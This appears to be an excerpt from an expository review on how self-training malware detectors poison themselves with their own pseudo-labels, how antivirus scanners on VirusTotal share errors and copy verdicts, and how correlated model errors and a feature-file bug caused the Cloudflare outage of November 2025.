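According to Tegegn and Rubin (2026), papers that introduce malware detectors often report scores of about 95 per cent, but their tests often have flaws such as duplicate samples and wrong labels. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed several sources of bias from the evaluation of DroidEvolver, a detector that retrains on labels it generates itself, called pseudo-labels. Its performance then deteriorated quickly. They traced the decline to flaws in how the system generated and used its pseudo-labels, and described it as a model that "poisons itself". Self-poisoning is the decline of a model that retrains on its own wrong labels.

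One of the biases was the mix of apps. The original data set contained 33,294 harmless and 34,722 malicious apps, so just over half were malicious. In the 2020–21 test by Alam and colleagues, the figure was about 4 per cent. This difference has a large effect on the quality of pseudo-labels. Suppose a pool catches 95 per cent of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones:

| Malicious apps among 10,000 | Correct "malicious" labels | Wrong "malicious" labels | Share of "malicious" labels that are wrong |
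|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 400 | 380 | 480 | 56% |

The pool is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one most of the apps it would label as malware and learn from are harmless. Its F1 score also falls from 95 to 60 per cent before any retraining, so a low F1 score on realistic data does not by itself show self-poisoning. Comparing the same pool with and without its updates gives better evidence.

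Kan and colleagues proposed a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, which keeps the pool but changes how it combines the models' scores into a decision and how it uses pseudo-labels in training. In the version that Alam and colleagues later tested, the system keeps a buffer of recent apps and updates a model when the consistency of its predictions on those apps falls below a threshold. The operator can also set the ratio of malicious to harmless apps in the buffer. Kan and colleagues tested how much label noise the method could tolerate and recommended using only high-quality pseudo-labels. They still considered the approach promising if designers take great care to avoid feedback loops.

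### How one wrong label spreads

An invented example with a simplified pool shows how such a loop can start. Each of the pool's five models gives an app a score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "harmless", and the sign of the total becomes the label. Any model whose score doesn't match the label then retrains, which moves its score for similar apps one point towards the label.

A new family of malware arrives, disguised as a torch app:

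| Model | Score for the first app | Score for the next app of the same family |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| D | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| E | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.0 | −5.0 |

Four of the five models classify the first app correctly, but model A is wrong by a wide margin and outweighs them, so the pool wrongly labels the app harmless. The four correct models retrain on that label, and all five then classify the next app as harmless.

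Nobody has examined either app, and the four additional votes for the second verdict are not independent evidence, because they result from A's error. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of confidence would still trust the second verdict much more than the first, and a filter that admits only unanimous labels would reject the first label but accept the second. A simple majority vote would have caught the malware before the update, but no way of combining the five verdicts would catch it afterwards. The pool has also reached a stable point for this family, because no model disagrees and so none retrains.

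The same rule would have repaired the pool if A had been right and the other four wrong. Without a label from outside, the system cannot distinguish the two cases.

In DroidEvolver, one team controls all five models, and one rule determines when each of them learns. The later designs also have a single owner. Experiments with these systems can therefore show how models influence one another through labels, but not what happens when several owners update their models without coordination. Security companies that copy one another's labels come closer to that situation. Separate owners might be safer, since each could keep its own expert labels and retrain at a different time. They might also be worse off, because none of them could see agreement rising across the whole pool or restore all the old versions at once.

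### Stricter rules for harmless labels

*MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the ADAPT group, tested DroidEvolver++ on 23 months of Android apps with its updates switched on and off. The updates lowered its F1 score by 2.65 per cent. This is direct evidence that the pool's own labels made the detector worse, although most of its poor performance had another cause.

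Their own method, MORPH, replaces the linear models with a single neural network and applies different standards to the two kinds of label. Malware developers try to make their apps look harmless, so a low-confidence "harmless" prediction may well be wrong. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware, so even a low-confidence "malicious" prediction is often right. Each month, MORPH takes a random sample of the apps to which the network assigns a probability above 0.6 of being malicious. It adds an equal number of the apps most confidently predicted to be harmless, then retrains the network on both groups and the original expert-labelled data.

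MORPH reached an average F1 score of 53.8 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent for DroidEvolver++. Most of this gap existed before either system had labelled anything. MORPH's updates improved its network's score by about 4 per cent. Without updates, the network would have scored about 50 per cent and DroidEvolver++'s linear pool about 25 per cent. MORPH also showed slight self-poisoning towards the end of the test.

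MORPH proved more useful as a supplement to expert labels. When the researchers replaced every second month's batch of 100 expert labels with a MORPH update, performance stayed about the same with half the labelling work. They do not expect full automation to work in every case. If a new malware family is so unusual that the network misses all of it, MORPH has no correct labels to learn from. Qiu and colleagues try to correct doubtful pseudo-labels before retraining. According to a summary of their work, their method missed an average of 47.6 per cent of malware in a test on ten years of data, compared with 76.0 per cent for MORPH.

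INSOMNIA, a network intrusion detector that Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues published in 2021, uses a second model to label the cases its neural network is unsure about. This much simpler model assigns each case to the class whose average it most resembles. This should help as long as the two models make different mistakes. When Alam and colleagues compared INSOMNIA with ADAPT on malware, the simple model did not work, so they replaced it with XGBoost and kept only the most confident labels. On one Android data set, this version performed well for about two years and then declined sharply. Both models learn from pseudo-labels, so their errors may have become more alike over time, although the experiment did not test this.

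### ADAPT: adjustable thresholds and mixed examples

ADAPT also applies a stricter standard to harmless labels, but it adjusts both thresholds every month:

new threshold = λ × average confidence this month + (1 − λ) × base threshold.

Suppose the base threshold for malware is 0.70, λ is 0.3 and the average confidence of this month's malware predictions has fallen to 0.60. The new threshold is (0.3 × 0.60) + (0.7 × 0.70) = 0.67, so the system admits some drifted malware that a fixed threshold would exclude.

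ADAPT takes two further steps to limit the damage from wrong labels. It creates variants of the training examples by replacing some of their features with values from other examples of the same class, and it discards any variant that the current model no longer assigns to that class. It also blends pairs of examples and their labels, a technique called mixup. A blend of 70 per cent malicious and 30 per cent harmless gets a label of 0.7, and training on such intermediate labels makes the model less prone to overconfidence. It then retrains the model on the new examples together with the original expert-labelled data.

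Alam and colleagues tested ADAPT on five data sets with three kinds of model. The table gives average F1 scores in per cent. XGBoost is the model in the second, fifth and sixth columns.

| Data set | No updates | DroidEvolver++ | INSOMNIA, adapted | ADAPT | Monthly correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 44.9 | 34.7 | 49.8 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| APIGraph (Android) | 66.5 | 42.3 | 68.1 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
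| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 60.8 | 88.2 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

ADAPT improved 12 of the 15 combinations of model and data set, including XGBoost on all five data sets. The other three got worse by at most 0.2 points. The largest gains were on the Android apps, which had the most room for improvement. Even so, ADAPT scored more than 10 points below retraining with correct labels there, and it missed 56.6 per cent of the malware on Drebin. On EMBER it did slightly better than retraining with correct labels, probably because it used variants and blends and the comparison model did not.

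DroidEvolver++ missed 65.6 per cent of the malware in APIGraph, but in EMBER it wrongly flagged 24.9 per cent of the harmless files. The comparison did not include the pool without updates, so the effect of any self-poisoning cannot be separated from the weakness of linear models. A self-trained version of adaptive random forest wrongly flagged 91.8 per cent of EMBER's harmless files but still had an F1 score of 69.7 per cent. More than half of the test files were malicious, so flagging every file would have scored about 69 per cent.

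Wrong labels also accumulated in ADAPT, mostly "malicious" labels on harmless apps, and the problem worsened after about four years of the APIGraph test. With XGBoost, the share of malware missed in that test fell from 42.7 to 22.2 per cent, but the false-alarm rate rose from 0.97 to 2.26 per cent. Given the size of the test set, this means roughly 2,850 more malicious apps caught and 2,260 more false alarms.

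The original expert labels seem to be an important safeguard. When Alam and colleagues withheld them after the initial training, XGBoost with ADAPT still improved slightly on APIGraph for the first 18 months. Over a longer period, its average F1 score was only 61.2 per cent, lower than the 66.5 per cent it achieved without updates. Even with the expert labels, errors can pass from one month to the next because each month's model labels the examples for its successor.

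A few well-chosen expert labels improved detection far more than additional pseudo-labels did. With 50 randomly chosen expert labels a month, XGBoost scored 62.5 per cent on Drebin. When the experts instead labelled the 50 apps the model was least certain about, it scored 81.3 per cent, and adding ADAPT raised this only to 81.7 per cent. These scores are not comparable with those in the table, where even a full set of correct labels gave only 68.3 per cent.

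None of these tests included an attacker who exploits the labelling. Someone who knew the method could submit apps that gradually shift what the model accepts as harmless. Alam and colleagues leave defences against this kind of poisoning to future work.

*Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android data sets that cover the same period. A gain on Drebin or APIGraph may therefore not carry over to another collection of apps.

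### LFreeDA: a new labeller every month

Li and Bertino's LFreeDA trains a new labelling model for each monthly update, using the original expert-labelled files and the latest unlabelled ones. It does not reuse the previous month's pseudo-labels, so mistakes in them cannot affect the next labelling model.

The labelling model treats each file as a small greyscale picture in which every byte becomes a pixel. It learns to describe files in a way that helps to separate malicious files from harmless ones but does not reveal whether a file is old or new. The model then labels the new files. LFreeDA keeps a label only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95 per cent and the file is not an outlier among the files with the same label. The second condition can catch confident mistakes. A separate classifier then learns from the expert labels and the pseudo-labels that LFreeDA kept. In the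 best version, this classifier reads a map of the paths that a program can take through its code, rather than a picture of its bytes.

The expert-labelled malware for the main test came from March to May 2024. Li and Bertino updated the system five times, from July to November, and tested each version on the following month. The filter kept 61 per cent of the files and raised label accuracy from 79.8 to 88.2 per cent. The final classifier averaged 82 per cent accuracy, between 7.6 and 12.6 points better than classifiers without updates. Classifiers that learned from correct labels were 2.8 to 4 points better still. When Li and Bertino simulated malware authors' encryption in one month's test files, the best version lost about 3.5 points.

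The test was easier than normal use in some respects. About a third of the files were malicious, far more than in the Android tests, which makes wrong "malicious" labels less common. The harmless files had no dates, so Li and Bertino assumed that harmless software had not changed over the period. The test also covered only six months. The system always returns to the same expert labels, so each month its labelling model has to work on files further in time from those labels, and a longer test might show it failing.

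LFreeDA did poorly when it had few examples of each kind of malware. On a data set with seven malware families, the labelling model was right less than half the time. After filtering, 77 per cent of the remaining labels were correct, but the final classifier's accuracy was only 52.9 per cent. An earlier method that used ten expert labels per class did better. Li and Bertino found that labelling became noticeably more accurate for classes with at least 244 new files, a number that is hard to reach for a malware family that has only just appeared.

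## Measurements of deployed scanners and classifiers

Commercial malware scanners have separate owners, who update them on their own schedules and can see the verdicts of one another's scanners. Most of what researchers know about the scanners' joint behaviour comes from VirusTotal, a Google-owned website. When a user uploads a file, VirusTotal runs it through as many as 70 scanners (IMDEA Software, 2023) and returns a verdict from each. Some security companies give the site a copy of their scanning software, while others let it send files to their servers.

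Most of these scanners combine learned models with signatures, which are rules that match known malicious code, and heuristics, which are rules of thumb about suspicious features. A VirusTotal verdict doesn't show which method produced it, so the evidence concerns independently updated detectors in general, not learned models specifically. It makes little difference to an attacker whether a detection disappeared because a vendor deleted a signature or retrained a model.

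The site also couples the scanners to one another and to other detectors. Security companies look up their rivals' verdicts, and researchers use the verdicts to label training data. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 research papers that relied on VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they turned many verdicts into one label, 50 called a file malicious if at least one scanner flagged it. Only 11 of the 115 allowed for later changes in the verdicts.

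### Planted false alarms

*On the way to better testing*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, describes how the Russian antivirus company tested in 2010 whether other companies copied its verdicts. Staff created 20 clean files and made Kaspersky's scanner flag ten of them as malicious. Over the next few days they repeatedly uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Ten days later, other companies' scanners were flagging all ten wrongly flagged files, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

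A German computer magazine had tried this the year before with one clean file. Kaspersky agreed to add a false detection for the file, and some months later more than 20 scanners on VirusTotal flagged it.

These tests are valuable because the error was planted deliberately. When two scanners flag the same real malware, both may simply be right, but the files here were harmless. The remaining alternative to copying is that some scanners' own heuristics flagged the files, and Kaspersky acknowledged that this probably explained some of the alarms. The ten files without a planted detection could have shown how many, but the post gives no result for them. Kaspersky also had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to persuade journalists to stop commissioning cheap scanner tests.

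Its complaint about those tests does suggest why companies would copy. A tester with hundreds of thousands of sample files cannot examine them all, and may count a file as malicious because several scanners flag it. If the file is actually clean, a company whose scanner correctly leaves it alone loses marks, and would score better by copying the others' mistake.

The tests planted false alarms, not misses, so they provide only indirect evidence about blind spots. Copying can reduce a scanner's misses, because it picks up detections its owner would not have found. But a scanner that flags a file only after others have flagged it gives no protection against an attack the others miss, and its remaining misses are more likely to be shared with other scanners.

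Copying may also have become less common since. In 2015 John Hawes of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin told SecurityWeek that false alarms used to spread very quickly from product to product, but that this had become considerably less common in the previous year or two as automated systems improved (*Kaspersky Denies Faking Malware to Hurt Competitors*).

The article was about a separate and much more serious allegation. Two unnamed former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly doctored common software files for more than ten years so that rivals' scanners would flag the genuine versions. Kaspersky denied it. The 2010 test is not evidence for the allegation, because Kaspersky itself published the test and the files it used were useless.

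### A year of daily verdicts

Zhu and colleagues followed 14,423 Windows program files that users first submitted to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. They had the site rescan every file daily for 396 days and recorded the verdicts of 65 scanners. About half of the files were flagged by at least one scanner on the first day.

The scanners flipped their verdicts 2.57 million times, or about once in every 133 daily verdicts, even though the files never changed. In 68 per cent of these flips, the scanner either reversed the flip the next day or was reversing one from the day before. Only 9 per cent of the files had no flips, and every scanner labelled those files harmless throughout.

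Three scanners, AegisLab, F-Secure and VIPRE, accounted for more than a third of the flips. Only Avast-Mobile had none, because it labelled every file harmless all year, so a stable scanner is not necessarily accurate.

Zhu and colleagues attribute 67 per cent of the flips to updates, because in those cases the scanner's update date had moved forward between the two scans. But VirusTotal updates its scanners daily, so an update will often fall between two daily scans even when the verdict doesn't flip, which weakens this evidence. A better test would compare how often verdicts flip with and without an update between scans.

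On day 175, the CrowdStrike scanner changed its verdict on 3,739 files, about a quarter of the collection, and changed it back a day later. For most of these files, the version used on day 175 was much newer than the one used on the days before and after. VirusTotal runs several copies of each scanner and had apparently updated some before others. A customer running mixed versions would get verdicts that depend on which copy receives the file. Mixed versions explain about 3 per cent of the flips. In another 15 per cent, the scanner's version and update date had not changed, and Zhu and colleagues found no good explanation. Version data were missing for the remaining 15 per cent.

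The combined verdict was much steadier than the individual ones, provided that it did not depend on a single scanner:

| Scanners that must flag a file before it counts as malicious | Files whose combined verdict changed at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

For any requirement from 2 to 31 scanners, the combined verdict changed on fewer than 10 per cent of the files, because one scanner's change rarely matters if enough others keep their verdict. But with a requirement of one, a temporary false alarm from any of 65 scanners can change the result. Fifty of the surveyed papers used this rule, so many published data sets might have had different labels if they had been collected on another day. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* reports that changes in VirusTotal's results also make a company's labels for malware families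 inconsistent over time, which can seriously weaken its security.

The counts also allow a rough estimate of blind spots. On the first day, 7,189 files were flagged by at least one of the 65 scanners, and 7,067 of them were flagged by at least one scanner on every day of the study. The other 120 or so, about 1.7 per cent, had at least one later day on which no scanner flagged them. Some of these may have been malware that every scanner missed that day. Others were probably clean files whose false alarms the owners had corrected. Nobody knows whether most files in the collection were malware, so 1.7 per cent is an upper limit on how often this group of scanners lost malware that it had recognised on the first day. That is reassuring for a group of 65 scanners, but few companies run that many.

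### Which scanners move together

The 65 scanners are not independent. If they were, it would be very unlikely for all of them to miss the same file. To compare each pair of scanners, Zhu and colleagues split the daily verdicts for a file into weeks. For each week, they counted the flips in each direction and measured the longest runs of "harmless" and "malicious" verdicts. Two scanners count as similar if these numbers match closely, which requires them to change their verdicts at around the same time.

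At the strictest setting, 16 scanners fell into five groups. The largest contained GData, ESET-NOD32, BitDefender, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, pairs in this group had almost identical records for 98 per cent of the files. Part of this agreement is trivial, since all scanners tend to agree about files that none of them ever flags. But even if a pair agreed on every file that looked harmless on the first day, the two scanners must also have agreed on about 96 per cent of the others. A second group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products. The other three groups were pairs with an obvious link, such as Kaspersky and ZoneAlarm, which uses Kaspersky's scanning engine.

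A buyer who installed two products from the largest group would gain very little from the second, as with the duplicated detectors in the theory of joint misses, and could not tell this from the product names.

Zhu and colleagues used the order of the flips to work out which scanners follow which. If one scanner starts flagging a file and another does the same within the next seven days, they count this as influence. The influence score is the share of the first scanner's flips that the second one follows. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit appeared to follow many others. Ikarus had the most influence on others in flagging new files, but no scanner led all the rest.

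The score can overstate influence, because a scanner that flips constantly will often follow another by chance. AegisLab flipped 359,221 times. If those flips were spread evenly over all the files that had any flips, AegisLab would have started flagging each file about once every 29 days, and by chance alone would have followed about a fifth of the other scanners' new detections within a week. AegisLab and F-Secure, the two scanners with the most flips, were also among the four that seemed easiest to influence, as one would expect if chance played a large part.

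Scanners tended to stop flagging a file soon after others had stopped, and were much less influenced by scanners that had called it harmless all along. An error report that reached several companies in the same week could explain this pattern. The companies may have been correcting a shared mistake about a clean file, or they may have removed several layers of protection against malware at almost the same time. The method cannot distinguish these cases.

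In a shorter test on 2,071 Android apps, the leaders and followers switched roles. F-Secure, Comodo, AegisLab and Arcabit, which had seemed to follow others on Windows files, now seemed to lead. This pattern fits a market where companies have different specialities better than one where weak companies always copy strong ones. Zhu and colleagues caution that influence, as they define it, need not mean copying. For instance, two companies may subscribe to the same outside blacklist, and one may act on it sooner.

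### How much is copying?

Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022), in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, question whether the agreement between scanners can be explained by direct links between companies, such as copying, licensing another company's technology, or having the same owner. They used 25.1 million VirusTotal reports from May 2006 to May 2016, covering 93 scanners. This collection is far larger than that of Zhu and colleagues, but it has only one report per file, so it cannot show whether a verdict flipped.

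Joyce and colleagues calculated the share of files on which each pair of scanners gave the same verdict, then tried to rebuild the table of these shares from simple layers. Each layer gives every scanner one weight and accounts for an amount of agreement between two scanners equal to the product of their weights, so weights of 0.9 and 0.8 would account for an agreement of 0.72. They kept adding layers until a new one explained less than a thousandth of the table. Sixteen layers explained 61 per cent of it. They conclude that direct links explain less of the agreement than the industry believes, and that the remaining roughly 39 per cent has more complicated causes.

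However, the 61 per cent is not a measure of how much copying occurs, because scanners can agree without any link between them. The two independent detectors in the earlier example each missed 10 per cent of attacks and still agreed on 82 per cent of them. A layer of weights can also fit this kind of agreement well, because good scanners agree with other good scanners. Comparing only the scanners' errors would be more informative, but that requires knowing which files are malicious.

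Before 2009, the layers after the first supplied about half of the explained agreement, which suggests separate circles of similar scanners. By 2014, these layers supplied almost none. Joyce and colleagues suggest that companies may have come to share information across the whole industry, partly through VirusTotal, though they could not confirm this. Agreement also shifted abruptly across many scanners in April and May 2011, and again from July 2014, for unknown reasons. When 14 scanners left the site at the start of 2009, average agreement rose from 0.577 to 0.679 within a month. A company that measures how often its detectors miss the same attacks therefore cannot assume that the figure will still hold a year later.

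Scanners can also make the same mistakes because their makers had the same idea. Zhu and colleagues tested this with files they knew to be malicious. They took four ransomware programs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, and disguised their code with two commercial tools, each of which produced 60 new files. They checked by hand that the disguised programs still did their damage and rescanned the files daily for about three months.

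By the end, 75 per cent of the scanners caught nearly all the files from one tool, but only 25 per cent did so for the other. The ransomware was the same, so the choice of tool alone made a class of attacks hard for most scanners to catch, as in Littlewood's explanation of shared failures.

They also made 80 harmless files by disguising a text editor and a sorting program. About three quarters of the scanners flagged at least one of these files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70 per cent. Honest companies also disguise code to protect it from copying, but many scanners apparently treat the disguise itself as a sign of malware, which could happen without any scanner company imitating another.

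Voting could not correct this error because so many scanners shared it. To make at least 95 per cent of alarms correct, Zhu and colleagues had to require agreement from about 45 to 55 scanners, and together the scanners then caught only about half of the malware. When ordinary clean programs were used instead of disguised ones, requiring agreement from 2 to 15 scanners worked well.

When several scanners give the same wrong verdict at about the same time, VirusTotal's records can thus look the same whether the scanners copied one another, shared data or shared methods. Each cause needs a different remedy. If scanners copy, a scanner's owner can stop using other companies' verdicts as labels. If they subscribe to the same blacklist, dropping those labels won't help, but a separate source of data might. If they all rely on the same clue, such as disguised code, the owner needs a different way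 to examine files. Watching more scanners for longer does not distinguish the three causes, but planting a known error, as Kaspersky did, can at least show whether other companies pick up a company's verdicts.

### Detections that disappeared

*A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes* (Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues, 2014) reports the most direct measurement of negative flips in deployed detectors. Researchers at City, University of London and the University of Maryland collected malware with honeypots, computers that pose as vulnerable machines to attract attacks. Attackers delivered 2,185 malicious files to the honeypots over 135 days, from November 2012 to March 2013. Each day, the researchers sent every file collected so far to VirusTotal, where up to 46 scanners examined it. Because attackers had tried to install these files, there is much less doubt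 that they are malicious than there is for the files Zhu and colleagues used.

The paper defines a regression as a scanner detecting a file one day and missing it the next. Of the 46 scanners, 40 regressed at least once. The paper's figures add up to 28,920 regressions, 74 per cent of them from one scanner, MicroWorld-eScan. For the other 45, fewer than one detection in a thousand disappeared by the following day.

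The paper does not report how long the regressions lasted, but its miss rates set a limit. If all 2,185 files had gone to a scanner on all 135 days, it would have given 294,975 verdicts. Multiplying this by the scanner's miss rate gives the most days of missed malware it could have had, counted file by file. Dividing by the number of regressions gives the longest that they could have lasted on average, leaving aside days with missing results:

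| Scanner | Miss rate | Files affected | Regressions | Average length, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee-GW-Edition | 0.07% | 117 | 145 | 1.5 days |
| Symantec | 0.16% | 99 | 108 | 4.3 days |
| TrendMicro-HouseCall | 0.36% | 537 | 626 | 1.7 days |
| TrendMicro | 2.05% | 589 | 703 | 8.6 days |
| CAT-QuickHeal | 4.77% | 1,643 | 1,663 | 8.5 days |
| MicroWorld-eScan | 16.45% | 2,023 | 21,494 | 2.3 days |

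Most of these gaps were therefore short, although a few days may be long enough for an attacker who happens to be using one of the affected files. Scanners with excellent average results also had such gaps. Symantec missed only 0.16 per cent of the malware, but at some point it stopped detecting 99 files it had already recognised.

The scanners seem to have regressed in different ways. CAT-QuickHeal stopped detecting three quarters of the files in the collection, nearly always once per file, which is what one or two bad updates would produce. MicroWorld-eScan lost and regained detection of the average affected file about 11 times. A company is unlikely to delete and restore the same rule that often, so some queries may have gone to old copies of the scanner and others to new ones, as with CrowdStrike.

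Two scanners with a common origin can also behave differently. Zhu and colleagues' later study placed GData and BitDefender in the same tight group. They already looked closely related in the 2012–13 data, because both had the same number of files whose malware names had changed once, the same number whose names had changed twice, and so on. Yet BitDefender regressed on two files and GData on 279. If the two shared an engine at that time, the difference must have come from what GData had built around it or from how VirusTotal ran it.

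Gashi and colleagues suspected that companies' scanners stop detecting some malware when the companies rewrite their detection rules. Competition pushes a company to keep its set of rules small and fast, so it may replace several specific rules with one general rule that misses some of the old cases. It may also delete a rule because it causes false alarms. The researchers could not see the rules, so they treated a change in the name a scanner gave to a piece of malware as a sign that the rules had changed. For example, a scanner might first give a file a generic name and later the name of a particular worm.

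For three scanners, days with more name changes also had more regressions, with correlations of 0.7 or higher. The strongest correlation, for Commtouch, came from a few short bursts of name changes that coincided with a handful of its nine regressions. Most scanners showed a weaker link, and for some it turned negative once the researchers left out the quiet days. F-Secure changed names 2,898 times and regressed five times, while ByteHero never changed a name and regressed 1,087 times. Either name changes are a poor sign of rule changes, or most rule changes do no harm. Gashi and colleagues speculate that companies with many name changes and no regressions test each update against old malware before they release it.

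These figures describe single scanners and do not show how often several of them stopped detecting the same file. Comodo missed 0.017 per cent of the malware and never regressed. Because a group never misses more than its best member, all 46 scanners together missed at most 0.017 per cent, or about 50 of the 294,975 possible cases. A detection lost by another scanner could affect the group only if Comodo had not yet learned to detect that file. This protection may have come with more false alarms, which the study could not measure because it contained no harmless files.

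The results may also differ for the products that people install. In 2013, VirusTotal ran only the signature-based part of each scanner, so another part of the product might have caught malware that the signatures no longer detected. Zhu and colleagues later installed the desktop versions of 36 scanners and kept them offline. On average, the desktop scanners disagreed with their VirusTotal versions on 25 and 29 per cent of the files in the two sets of disguised ransomware. Most VirusTotal versions caught more malware than their desktop counterparts, and most also raised more false alarms.

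### Commercial classifiers and language models

Companies also sell learned classifiers, for example to recognise speech, faces or the mood of a text. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) asked whether updates to such services help the people for whom every service gives a wrong result. They compared services for text, images and speech on 11 data sets, some of them over several years. In every setting, some people received a wrong result from all the services.

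When a service improved, the group of people whom every service failed rarely shrank, because the improvements mostly helped people for whom another service already worked. Suppose, for example, that three services each get ten of 100 people wrong, and that four of these people are the same for all three. One company then corrects three of its errors, all on people whom another service already handled correctly. Its error rate falls from 10 to 7 per cent, but every service still fails the same four people.

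Retraining can create new joint misses, but the updates that Toups and colleagues studied mostly left old ones in place. Such an update helps a customer who can choose between services less than its test score suggests, and it leaves the joint misses as useful to an attacker as before. Some joint misses may occur because a person is hard to classify from the data that any service receives, though, and a wrong label in the test set can make every service look wrong at once.

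Language models also share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

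If this pattern holds, replacing two weak models with two strong ones reduces each model's errors but makes the remaining errors overlap more. The joint miss rate rises only if the greater overlap outweighs the improvement, as it did for the two retrained detectors. Even if the rate falls, a company that uses one model to check another should expect less benefit from the second model than its accuracy implies.

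Comparisons between models do not show what happens when one company updates a model inside a working system. As with the scanners, they also do not show why models make the same mistakes. Two models may give the same wrong answer because their makers trained them on the same web pages, because one learned from the other's output, or because the question misleads any system that learns from text. An error in the answer key would also inflate the apparent agreement, because accurate models would all give the correct answer and the test would count it as a shared mistake.

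## Incident reports from security infrastructure

After a serious failure, the company responsible sometimes publishes a report on what went wrong. These reports are good evidence about causes because the company's engineers can read their own code, logs and update records, which the researchers who studied VirusTotal could not see. However, the company decides what to include. The reports are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because companies mostly write them about failures that customers have already noticed.

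### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its proxy software receives each request for a customer's site, applies security checks and passes the request on. One check, Bot Management, uses a learned model to estimate whether a person or an automated program sent the request. According to *Bot scores*, a page of Cloudflare's customer documentation, the score runs from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Cloudflare controls the model, but customers write their own rules for what to do at each score.

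The model evaluates requests using a set of traits, or features, listed in a separate file. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that bot detection could keep up with attackers. To build the file, a program queried a database system for the columns of a particular table. Cloudflare (2025) explained in a report published on the day of the outage that the query named the table but not its database. This had always worked because the results covered only one database, "default". The underlying data was in a second database, "r0", which users could already access indirectly but whose tables did not appear in the results.

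At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare deployed a change that made access to r0 explicit. It wanted to control permissions more finely, so that one user's bad query could not affect others. The query now returned columns from both databases, which filled the feature file with duplicates. In a sense the database had improved, since it now gave users accurate information about all the tables they could reach. But the program that built the feature file had come to depend on the incomplete results, much as the combiner in the email example depended on inflated scores for harmless PDFs.

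The proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features, and the model used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software failed. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but 60 features would have to more than triple to pass 200, and Cloudflare does not explain the difference in its report.

### Why the network kept recovering

Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually. If the query ran on a part that already had the new permissions, it produced a bad file, and otherwise a good one. Every five minutes, the network received one or the other, so it failed, recovered and failed again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services from outside, reports that the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

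Chance could easily produce those three results, though they might suggest a regular cycle. If half the cluster has the new permissions and each query runs on a random part of it, each new file has an even chance of being bad. Three files in a row will then alternate between good and bad a quarter of the time. Once every part of the cluster had the new permissions, all the files were bad and the network stopped recovering.

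ThousandEyes explains the pattern slightly differently. Cloudflare says the whole system recovered and failed together, whereas ThousandEyes says that at any given moment some proxies had loaded good files while others had crashed on bad ones, and that the mix shifted with each refresh. Both companies attribute the rhythm to the five-minute refresh.

The recoveries misled Cloudflare's engineers, because an internal error does not usually come and go. They first suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a network with traffic, and there had been several recently. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at about the same time, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting the page as well as Cloudflare's network.

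An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers began investigating a minute later. They started with a storage service that was returning many errors because it depended on the proxy. They became confident only at 13:37 that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an old, correct file to the whole network, which restored most traffic. The last affected services recovered at 17:06.

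### Two proxies and a score of zero

Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, a change unrelated to the outage, so both versions received the same bad file. The new proxy returned errors, so visitors could not reach customers' sites. The old proxy kept working but gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

Zero is not on the scale from 1 to 99. Cloudflare's documentation defines it as "not computed" and warns that it doesn't mean a request is safe or human. But a customer's rule may simply compare the score with a number. The table applies three of the rules suggested in Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots* to a score of zero:

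| Customer's rule | Effect when every score is zero |
|---|---|
| Block scores below 30 | Blocks human visitors as well as bots |
| Block scores of exactly 1 | Blocks nobody |
| Challenge scores above 1 and below 30 | Challenges nobody |

The first rule explains the false positives that Cloudflare reported among customers who used bot scores to block traffic. The other two, which are part of Cloudflare's suggested baseline protection, would have let every bot through with a score of zero. Cloudflare's report does not mention this effect, but it follows from the wording of the rules, provided that some customers on the old proxy used rules like these. Those customers would have seen no error page and received no complaints from visitors.

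Neither site's owner had changed anything that day, but the same wrong value could therefore cause false alarms at one site and missed detections at the other, depending on how each owner had written a rule.

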